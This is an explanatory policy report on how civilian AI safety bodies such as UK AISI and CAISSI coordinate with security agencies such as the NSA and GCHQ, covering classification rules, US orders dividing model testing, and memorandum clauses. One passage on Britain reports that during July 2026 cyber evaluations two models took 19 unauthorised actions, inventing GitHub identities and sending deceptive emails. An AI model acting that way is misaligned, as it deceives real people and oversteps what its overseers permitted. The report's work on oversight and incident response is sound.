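# Liaison between civilian AI safety bodies and security agencies: how to set up regular contact without full disclosure

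## What a liaison arrangement is and why civilian AI bodies need one

A liaison arrangement is a standing, written agreement for regular contact between two organisations that stay separate and do not open their files to each other. Intelligence services have kept up such arrangements with police forces, government scientists and foreign services for decades. A newer pairing dates from about 2023, when governments began to set up civilian AI bodies: organisations outside the security agencies that evaluate advanced AI models for safety or security risks. Their counterparts are the security agencies, meaning the intelligence, signals-intelligence, domestic-security and nuclear-security organisations that work largely with classified material. (Signals intelligence is the interception of communications and other electronic signals.)

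Civilian AI safety bodies and security agencies need each other because some of the most serious questions about a new model have partly secret answers. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent or break into a power company's network has to know which steps are hard. Some of that knowledge is classified, and the people who can read it may have neither access to the unreleased model nor much practice in testing one.

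Governments have published little about how this contact works from day to day. The public record on the AI bodies consists mostly of their own web pages, presidential orders and news reports. These establish which bodies exist and who is supposed to talk to whom. Older arrangements in cryptography, counter-terrorism and nuclear inspection are better documented, and most evidence about how liaison works in practice comes from them.

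### The bodies and their names

Britain's civilian AI body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*, the department said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks. The institute was also to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, and to build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ.

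The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that the commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

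The latest name follows from an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that the order covers agencies' official communications, websites and policy documents, and that it uses "super intelligence" to mean the same technologies as "artificial intelligence" in existing law. The phrase in an agency's title therefore doesn't imply that the agency deals with machines cleverer than people. Older documents may keep the old wording, according to the text of the order in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, so both terms will be in use for years.

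The same substitution explains a change at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency. The NSA's director announced an AI Security Center in September 2023, as Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reported. It is safe to infer that the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center is the same centre renamed. DefenseScoop's *NSA opening AI Security Center* placed the original centre within the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the agency's website now lists the Super Intelligence Security Center, and the new name only replaces "AI" with the president's preferred term. The centre's position may change, because the NSA began to reorganise itself in September 2026 into five "mission centers", one of them for AI. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, found it unclear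 what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center.

| Body in December 2026 | Earlier names | Parent organisation | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | AI Safety Institute (to February 2025) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Civilian AI body |
| CAISSI | US AI Safety Institute (to June 2025); CAISI (to autumn 2026) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Civilian AI body |
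| Super Intelligence Security Center | AI Security Center (to autumn 2026) | NSA | Part of a security agency |
| NCSC | None | GCHQ | Part of a security agency |

Of the two civilian bodies, UK AISI has far more resources. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and in October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. CAISSI receives $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put that at about one-eighth of the British budget, and reported that the centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

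Turnover at the top is one practical reason to want a standing, written arrangement, since contact that depends on personal acquaintance has to start again when the leadership changes. Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director earlier in 2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, and a director with that background can settle a good deal by telephone. By 30 November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who used that title in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had moved to a new role as vice-chair at the end of September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In Washington, one director of the US centre lasted days and the next a few months.

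### What each side has and lacks

The civilian body's main asset is access to models. AI developers let UK AISI test leading systems before release and give it a privileged view of their development work. CAISI has comparable agreements. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that agreed to testing before and after deployment.

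This kind of access depends on continued goodwill. The Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models. UK AISI had resumed its tests by October 2026, on models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

Evaluation also takes skill, because a model's score on a dangerous task depends heavily on the instructions, tools and time that testers give it. A careless test can make a capable model look harmless. UK AISI recruits from industry, universities and nonprofit laboratories for this work. It can also publish, and it gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, so that outside researchers can use it, extend it and find flaws in it.

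A civilian body does not produce intelligence. It has no intercepted messages showing which groups are trying to misuse which models, and no weapons designs or unpublished software flaws to compare with a model's answers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the US centre the task of leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, and of coordinating with the intelligence community and the defence, energy and homeland security departments.

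Security agencies have much of what civilian AI bodies lack, including threat intelligence, secret technical knowledge, and buildings and computer networks where staff may lawfully handle it. The NSA founded its AI centre partly to use "foreign intelligence insights" to protect AI systems. The Energy Department and its national laboratories hold most of the American knowledge about nuclear weapons. Ten of those laboratories joined the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the US AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024 and chaired. The NSA was also a founding member, and by May 2026 people from more than ten agencies were taking part. The taskforce shows that civilian and security bodies in the US have regular contact. NIST's public account of it lists members and aims but gives no examples of the information they exchange.

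Security agencies lack access to some of the AI models they want. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to developers because it wanted "access to all the models". He did not confirm whether any company had yet given the NSA a model before its public release (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*, 2026), or say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). If those talks succeed, the NSA will depend less on CAISI for access, and the case for liaison in the United States will rest more on CAISI's evaluation skill and public credibility.

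### The rules on secret information

Governments classify information by the harm its release could do. The United States uses three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, which correspond to "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. Britain's levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret, and Official covers most routine government work. The level applies to the information itself, so an official who repeats a Secret finding from memory at a conference has disclosed it, just as if they had handed over the report. American law is stricter about information on nuclear weapon design. It is classified from the moment anyone creates it, inside government or out, so a tester who gets a chatbot to produce weapon details could end up with classified material on an ordinary laptop.

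To see classified material, a person needs a clearance, which is an official finding, after vetting, that they may see material up to a stated level. Vetting covers matters such as finances, criminal record and foreign ties. It can take months, and some people cannot pass it for reasons unrelated to their honesty, such as citizenship.

Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a security clearance sees only the classified material that a task requires, which is less than outsiders tend to assume. A chemist at UK AISI with the highest clearance has no right to browse GCHQ's reports on chemical weapons. Someone has to decide that a particular report bears on the chemist's task, and that person usually works for the agency that owns the report.

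Originator control also lets whoever produced a piece of information decide who else may receive it. Suppose GCHQ gives the NSA a report under this rule, and an NSA analyst sees that it bears on a test CAISI is about to run. The analyst cannot share the report, even with a CAISI employee who has the right clearance and an obvious need for it, until GCHQ agrees. Agencies follow the rule because sources stop providing information when it spreads further than they expected. An agency that wants to help a civilian body may therefore have to refuse or stay silent.

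### Why neither side knows what to ask for

The central difficulty of liaison is that these rules may prevent either side from revealing that it holds certain information, and the other side cannot ask for information it does not know exists.

Suppose a civilian body tests whether a model can help someone produce a certain toxin. The open literature treats one purification step as the main obstacle, the model fails at that step, and the testers rate the risk as low. Meanwhile, an agency has learned from an intercepted message that a foreign group has found a way around the step, so the test no longer measures anything useful. The testers won't ask about the workaround because they have no reason to suspect it exists. The agency's analysts may not know about the test. If they do, they may be unable to correct it, since a warning could reveal that someone is reading the group's messages. Even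 if they only advised the testers to drop the purification question, an attentive chemist could infer that there is a way around the step.

The same thing happens in the other direction. Testers working under a confidentiality agreement with a developer may notice that an unreleased model is unusually good at finding one kind of software flaw. The agreement limits what they can share, much as classification limits what an agency can share. An agency that defends government networks would badly want this information but has no way of knowing it exists.

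Questions can also reveal sensitive information. An agency that asks whether a model can help with one specific missile component tells the testers which component worries it, so the question itself may be classified. If the two sides only answer each other's requests, they will therefore miss much of what matters. Regular meetings at least let each side describe its work in general terms, so the other may notice an overlap that nobody thought to ask about.

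### Liaison compared with separation and merger

Keeping a civilian AI safety body and a security agency apart would free the body from any suspicion that spies had shaped its findings, and the agency would run no risk of leaks through it. But the body would have to build its tests only on public knowledge. Those tests could miss the step that holds attackers back, or flag information as dangerous when every capable adversary already has it. The body might also publish a test question without realising that it touches on a secret. An agency working alone would set danger thresholds with little experience of how much scores vary between testers.

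The opposite approach is to put the civilian body inside the agency. There would be one chain of command, one set of clearances and no agreement to negotiate. The body could still publish, as the NCSC regularly does from within GCHQ. But the parent agency would decide what the testers could release, and the body would lose researchers who were unable or unwilling to go through vetting.

Developers would also have reason to be cautious. A signals-intelligence agency breaks into other people's systems as well as defending its own government's, and it may want a powerful model for its own use. In August, Kosiba described talks about testing as part of a push to acquire new systems faster. A company might reasonably be more willing to give a model to a civilian tester than to an agency that is also a customer and runs its own operations.

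Merging the two bodies would also leave some of the barrier to sharing information in place, because need-to-know rules apply within an agency as well as between agencies. The NSA, for example, put its AI centre in an unclassified building outside its gates to work with companies and universities, so open and secret work were separated even within the agency.

No government has tried all three courses and compared them, so the preference for liaison rests on argument and on analogy with other fields. The preference is reasonable where the civilian body's value depends on outsiders' trust, as UK AISI's does with developers and the researchers who use its tools. It is weaker where the civilian body is too small to do its share of the work, and CAISSI, at $10 million a year, may be nearly that small. Liaison has drawbacks even between well-matched partners. It takes up the time of cleared staff,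 who are scarce, and a civilian body that relies on an agency for its best information may become reluctant to contradict it. Either side can also withhold more than the rules require, and the other has no direct way to tell.

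## Deciding which body does what

Before a civilian AI body and a security agency can agree on what to share, they have to settle who leads on each risk, who only advises, and who speaks to the developers, because those choices determine who needs which secrets. The United States is the best-documented case, because it has tried two very different divisions of the work since 2024 and published the main texts of both. The texts are good evidence of what presidents told agencies to do, but what the agencies then did is known mostly from press reports, many of them based on unnamed officials.

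### How NSM-25 divided the work

President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. Section 3.3 broadly divided responsibility for AI testing by whether the work was open or secret.

On the open side, the Commerce Department was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models (the most advanced at a given time) before their release, through the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. The institute's remit covered cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own. The Energy Department led all work on nuclear risk. The strict secrecy law on nuclear weapon design probably explains this, since a civilian tester could hardly have asked a model detailed questions about warheads and kept the work unclassified.

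On the secret side, NSM-25 gave the NSA 120 days to build a capability for rapid classified testing of whether a model could assist offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department had the same deadline for nuclear and radiological risks, working mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The department's more detailed instructions required facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, a way for experts to probe a model by hand, and the legal and technical means to move a company's model into those facilities quickly. Once the NNSA had a model at the right classification level, it had 30 days to finish an initial evaluation. Where appropriate, it also had to test a version modified to perform better.

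NSM-25 named no leader for classified AI tests on chemical and biological weapons. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to draw up a roadmap, which had to consider, among other things, how to keep people from mistaking the evaluations for weapons development. Homeland Security would supply threat information and help interpret results, and the Energy Department would set up a pilot project with suitable facilities. Knowledge of these weapons is spread over several departments, which may be why the drafters put off choosing a leader.

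Any agency that ran or paid for safety tests also had to share the results with the institute within 30 days of finishing, "consistent with applicable protections for classified and controlled information". That qualification left a large gap, because an agency might be able to pass on very little of a result that drew on another service's report under originator control. The deadline was also long compared with the pace of releases. If the NSA had finished a test ten days before a model came out, it could have sent the result twenty days after the release and still been on time.

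Finally, NSM-25 made the institute the government's primary point of contact with developers for testing. If the institute or any other agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding and any recommended fixes to the developer. A company preparing a release would then get one message, when it might otherwise have got three conflicting ones. The drawback is that a civilian body may have to deliver a warning it cannot explain. The developer's engineers will want to know which task the model performed and how well, and the institute's staff may not know or may not be allowed to say.

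Agencies could still test models they were considering buying without going through the single channel, and the institute had no say in whether a model suited military or intelligence work. The NSA could therefore be talking to a company as a customer while the institute was talking to the same company about safety.

It is hard to judge how well this would have worked. Every deadline in section 3.3 fell after President Trump took office in January 2025. The text stayed in force until June 2026, and the TRAINS taskforce gave the agencies a place to meet, but there appears to be no public record of how often they kept to the 30-day rule.

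### What replaced it in June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Three days later, he signed a memorandum known as NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026).

One line of NSPM-11 rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The rest is about how military and intelligence agencies should buy, use and protect AI. It has no equivalent of NSM-25's section 3.3. It names no civilian lead for unclassified tests, sets no deadline for sharing results and provides no single channel for warnings. The commerce secretary was among the addressees of Biden's NSM-25 but is not among those of Trump's NSPM-11.

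NSPM-11 gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI developers. These may include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff, and joint red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. Agencies are to "coordinate and deconflict" their contacts with industry "when practicable". The NSA and the director of national intelligence also had to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so the public text may not describe the whole arrangement.

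Executive Order 14409 assigns responsibility for deciding which models warrant special handling, which NSM-25 had given to nobody. It covers only cyber capabilities. A classified benchmarking process measures a model's cyber skills and sets the threshold for calling it a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend government networks and critical infrastructure, build this process. They must consult several White House officials and, through the director of NIST, the Commerce Department. The director of the NSA determines whether a model is covered, and must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and, as appropriate, other defence officials. The order does not name NIST among those to be consulted on this determination.

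A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it authorises no licensing requirement.

| Task | NSM-25 (October 2024) | Order 14409 and NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
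|---|---|---|
| Unclassified tests | Civilian institute leads, except on nuclear risk | Not assigned |
| Classified cyber tests | NSA, in coordination with the institute | Treasury, NSA and CISA build the benchmark and consult NIST |
| Deciding which models are "covered" | No such category | NSA director |
| Nuclear tests | Energy Department | Not assigned |
| Classified chemical and biological tests | Joint roadmap, no leader | Not assigned |
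| Results to the civilian body | Within 30 days | No rule |
| Contact with developers about testing | Civilian institute | Several agencies |

CAISI still has the task of leading unclassified evaluations, but it is now based on instructions from the Commerce Department and no longer on a presidential directive that also addressed the security agencies.

Specialists read the order differently. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien named the Treasury, the NSA and CISA as leading the benchmarking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the NSA first for the same task and left the Treasury off the list. It also noted that the order leaves the proper roles in building the benchmark unclear. The order's wording on the final decision is also ambiguous.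 "Such a determination" follows a phrase about setting the threshold, so it could mean fixing the threshold, judging a particular model, or both. Rosen and O'Brien took it to mean that the NSA director decides which models are covered.

### What "lead", "coordinate" and "consult" mean

None of these documents defines verbs such as "lead", so what they mean in practice depends largely on custom. The body that leads on a task usually writes the first draft, is responsible for meeting the deadline and makes the decisions unless someone above it intervenes. It doesn't necessarily get funding for the task. Order 14409 relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the software-flaw clearinghouse the order directed it to set up.

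Coordination is a weaker right. A body that has it can expect to see the lead body's plans before they are final and to have time to object. If the two cannot agree, the dispute goes to the White House. A body with only a right to consultation can give advice, but the lead body can ignore it.

Suppose the NSA wants to drop a test question about software flaws that CAISSI considers well judged. If CAISSI leads, it can keep the question. If the NSA leads in coordination with CAISSI, the two have to resolve the disagreement or ask someone senior to settle it. If the NSA only has to consult CAISSI, it can hear CAISSI's view and drop the question anyway. Under the order, the three lead bodies only have to consult NIST, CAISSI's parent, when they design the benchmark. When the NSA director decides on a covered model, NIST has no guaranteed hearing, although the director may choose to ask for its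 view.

The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, announced in November, offers an unusually concrete example of coordination. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's summary, the department's offices should, when the task force asks, notify it as they seek to open an AI investigation and again before they seek charges. Prosecutors still run their cases, but the task force hears in time to object. A civilian AI body negotiating with an agency should want terms this specific, including notice of a named step by a fixed point and an official who settles disputes, because the words "in coordination with" promise much less by themselves.

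Companies also take problems to whoever they trust to act on them, regardless of formal roles. When Amazon had concerns about safety at Anthropic, its contact in government was the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Naming one point of contact will therefore work only if other officials refer companies there.

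### Carrying out the order since August 2026

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August but would not publish it, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework.

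Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework using accounts from people briefed at a White House meeting on 4 August. By their account, it applies to closed models (those whose underlying files the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Various administration officials carry out the review, and no single agency is in charge of it. The NSA director may decide which models are covered, but it is unclear who decides when a review is finished or what the company should be told at the end.

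Officials also seemed confused. CNN found little consensus in the White House over who was ultimately responsible for AI oversight. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If so, the order may have changed who was in charge of the tests more than it changed the tests themselves.

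The Commerce Department took the strongest government action of the summer, using its export powers rather than its testing centre. On 12 June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that this made a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. The 2024 and 2026 arrangements both assign testing in some detail, but neither settles who decides what to do about a bad result, so the decision falls to whichever department has a usable legal power.

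On 4 October Trump added another coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, which reports to the president and the White House chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its vice-chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent. The June order had made CISA one of the benchmark's three builders.

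The Force has 120 days, until about February 2027, to report on AI risks, including standards for advanced models and whether the law should make laboratories report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force's charter treats industry as the main manager of AI risk and allows the Force's functions to pass to a government agency later, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal. The present division of work may therefore be temporary, so CAISSI and the NSA have a reason to write down what they do for each other before someone reassigns the work.

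The Force already deals directly with developers. On 3 December its members met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and aimed to have board committees review compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A body chaired by the head of the intelligence community is setting dates with developers for safety checks. Under NSM-25, the civilian institute would probably have handled those discussions.

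Incident reports go to several places too. On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA published ten voluntary practices for accidents during the training and testing of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). Developers should share details of incidents and near-misses with both CAISSI and the NSA's centre, on top of any report they must legally send CISA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The Force also called for incident reports, in remarks covered by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

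There is a good argument for sending reports to both centres. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explained that the computer system is the target in an ordinary cyber incident, whereas in these cases the AI system is the source. The NSA knows about intrusions and CAISSI knows about model behaviour, so each may see something the other would miss. With direct reporting, CAISSI also doesn't have to wait for the NSA to release the facts. The drawback is duplicated effort, since two teams may question the same engineers during an emergency unless they have agreed beforehand which team will contact them.

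CAISSI has continued to work in the open. In October Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data and tests, published a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In November the centre asked for public comment on draft guidance for measuring uplift, meaning the extra help a model gives its user, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The new division of work partly resembles the old one, since the civilian centre develops open methods and the NSA handles the secret cyber threshold. However, there is no longer a written duty to tell the civilian centre what the secret tests found.

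CAISI's place in government is also uncertain. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

### France and Britain

France gives a security office the coordinating role but shares the testing among several bodies. In January 2025, the government announced INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which is a federation of existing bodies and has no legal status of its own. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, steers it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. The members do the technical work: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, which belongs to the secretariat; Inria, the computer science research institute; LNE,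 the national measurement and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a government data-science unit that supports digital regulation.

The secretariat already coordinates ministries on defence and security, so it has cleared staff and the standing to call other departments to a meeting. It is not an intelligence service, and ANSSI's job is defence. France leaves offensive cyber operations to its armed forces and intelligence services. A developer that lends a model to ANSSI is therefore not lending it to an agency that breaks into other people's computers, which is a worry with the NSA. INESIA's likely weakness is that, as in any federation, each member has its own budget and priorities. A coordinator may struggle to get a research institute to put its projects aside because a company plans to release a model next week. These points concern INESIA's structure and are little evidence of how well it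 performs.

In Britain the civilian body, UK AISI, leads in practice, even on cyber attacks, where GCHQ has much secret expertise. The NCSC and the defence laboratory contribute as partners.

Because UK AISI leads on cyber tests, it is also responsible for accidents during them. In its July 2026 evaluations, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The models invented identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off key safeguards for the test, and it is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring. Network defenders could mistake such an attack for the work of a hostile state, so whichever body runs these tests needs to tell the cyber-defence agency when they start and have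 a contact there it can reach at any hour.

### Who should lead

Security agencies have the best claim to lead on cyber risk. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, so it knows which steps stop real attackers. Intelligence agencies wanted a larger role in evaluating models because of such risks, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. Before the June order, the White House had considered having the NSA, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence oversee the reviews, according to a New York Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

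The NSA's knowledge of software flaws helps little in judging whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work. Rosen and O'Brien included their colleague Theo Bearman's call to widen the definition of covered models to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. If the government did that without changing who decides, the NSA director would rule on subjects that other departments know better. NSM-25's approach of choosing a leader for each risk makes more sense, even though it left the hardest case unresolved.

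Supporters of agency leadership can also point to speed. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reported that the order gives the government 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the change because companies could comply without delaying releases. An agency that writes the test, runs it and judges the result avoids handovers between organisations, each of which takes up a noticeable share of 30 calendar days. But a single agency can become a bottleneck, and several teams working in parallel may finish sooner. Bearman doubted that government evaluators alone could keep up with the number of new models, and wanted qualified outsiders to share the load.

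Secrecy is perhaps the simplest argument for having the NSA do the testing itself. Its staff can compare a model's answers directly with classified material, and nobody has to negotiate the release of that material to another organisation, which removes much of the difficulty of liaison. The drawback is that no outsider sees the questions, and an outsider might notice that one is badly written.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the order lets the NSA director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model is released without review, and if it is too low, ordinary models fill the queue. In either case, the people best able to see the error are those who made it. On paper, the director has less control than the federation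 suggests, because the Treasury and CISA help build the benchmark. But neither is likely to overrule the NSA on how difficult a cyberattack is to carry out.

The federation proposed that federally funded research and development centres check the evaluations. These are laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The federation accepted that an extra assessor would take time and money but thought this manageable, since the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. They also take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and would choose them under this plan. They would probably be good at finding technical errors but less good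 at standing up to an NSA director who disagreed.

Others want a civilian agency in charge. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to create a civilian-led system, told Nolan's readers that such an agency "can be seen and questioned". The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, preferred that companies voluntarily share models with CAISI a few weeks before release. It argued that a new regulatory choke point would become a political tool. Civilian control only partly protects against political use, since the Commerce Department, itself a civilian agency, imposed the export controls in June. A more immediate problem is that CAISI is too small to take over classified cyber testing now.

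Dividing the task further makes the choice easier. Writing a realistic cyber test requires secret knowledge, so the NSA should lead on writing the questions. Checking whether the scores are reliable requires skill in evaluation, and is better done by someone who did not write the questions. CAISI could do this check for a few important models a year, with the power to order a rerun. It would need only a handful of cleared staff, though the NSA would have to let them see how the test works.

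## Writing the agreement and its limits on passing information on

Once the two sides have divided the work, their staff need to know what they may hand over, to whom and for what use. Organisations usually set this out in a memorandum of understanding, a signed text on how they intend to work together. No memorandum between a civilian AI body and a security agency appears to be public. The closest published model is the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) between the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. The ICO enforces British data-protection law and can fine a company for poor security, while the NCSC helps the same company when hackers break in. Like UK AISI, the ICO is a civilian body that deals with the same companies as the NCSC, although UK AISI cannot fine anybody.

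### Purpose and named contacts

The purpose clause sets out what the recipient may do with the information. The ICO and the NCSC listed six areas of joint work, including security standards, incident management and press statements. A general phrase such as "national security" would permit nearly anything. Suppose UK AISI gave GCHQ a model's hacking scores under such a phrase, intending to help defend hospitals. UK AISI would have no grounds to object if GCHQ then used the scores to choose a tool for breaking into a foreign network. An AI agreement would be safer if it limited use to designing, running and interpreting tests of AI models and fixing the weaknesses they reveal, and expressly excluded procurement and intelligence operations. A narrow list will eventually miss something, so the drafters need an easy way to add to it. The ICO and the NCSC, for example, can agree minor changes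 in writing at any time.

The drafters also decide whether the agreement is legally binding. The ICO and the NCSC signed a statement of intent that creates no legal obligations, which is normal between public bodies. But a developer can't rely on such a statement, so its protection has to come from its own contract with the civilian body.

Without named contacts, an urgent question goes to a general mailbox or to an acquaintance who has changed jobs. An agreement can name either people or posts. The British memorandum names two senior posts on each side, so the contacts stay valid when someone resigns. Deputy directors are well placed to keep an agreement in order but not to answer technical questions at the weekend, so an AI agreement should also name a working-level contact for each kind of risk.

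The memorandum's rules for incidents are also worth copying. When both bodies are dealing with the same breach, they coordinate to avoid hindering the victim's repairs, and the NCSC leads if several departments are involved. In October 2026 the British government gave the NCSC, UK AISI and the digital and culture department the joint task of working out how to contain incidents caused by AI agents, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

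### Categories, markings and storage

Listing the categories of information to be shared saves staff from asking a lawyer about every document. Under their agreement, the NCSC gives the ICO threat assessments, and the ICO gives the NCSC incident reports, sometimes as totals and sometimes about a single company. The weakness is that each side decides for itself what is "appropriate and relevant" to its functions, so neither can object if it receives nothing. An AI agreement could be firmer about a few items. For instance, it could require the agency to respond to a draft test within ten working days, even if it can only say that it has no comments.

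Markings are the labels that show how to handle a document. Besides classification levels, many cyber-security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, which runs from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). Under the British memorandum, the sender's label determines how a document is protected. Company papers fit badly into this system. "Confidential" on a developer's report is a commercial label, but it is also the lowest level of US classification. The two sides should agree in advance how an agency's network will treat company labels.

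The civilian body and the agency should also agree on what happens when an agency analyst copies a developer's result into a Secret report. Unless the agreement keeps the original at its existing classification level, the civilian body may no longer be able to discuss its own finding with the company that owns the model.

The recipient can hold a copy or read the material on the owner's premises. The ICO and the NCSC agree safeguards case by case for anything Secret or above, and may restrict access to named or cleared ICO staff. Reading on site is slower, but it leaves fewer copies to lose. This matters even more for a model's weights, the files of numbers that make it work, because anyone who copies them has the whole model, and the developer can no longer see how that copy is used or switch it off.

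### Disputes, review and exit

The next clause in most agreements covers onward disclosure, which is whether the recipient may pass the information to someone else. The default is usually originator control, which means the sender must agree first. Developers' secrets, information law and foreign partners complicate that default, and this section discusses them after the remaining clauses.

Disputes under the British memorandum go no further than the named contacts. That is adequate for a misunderstanding, but the contacts may themselves be the people who disagree. The side that holds the information then gets its way by delaying, especially when a model is due for release in three weeks. An AI agreement needs short deadlines, perhaps two working days for the contacts to settle a dispute and three for the heads of both bodies, after which a named official above them decides.

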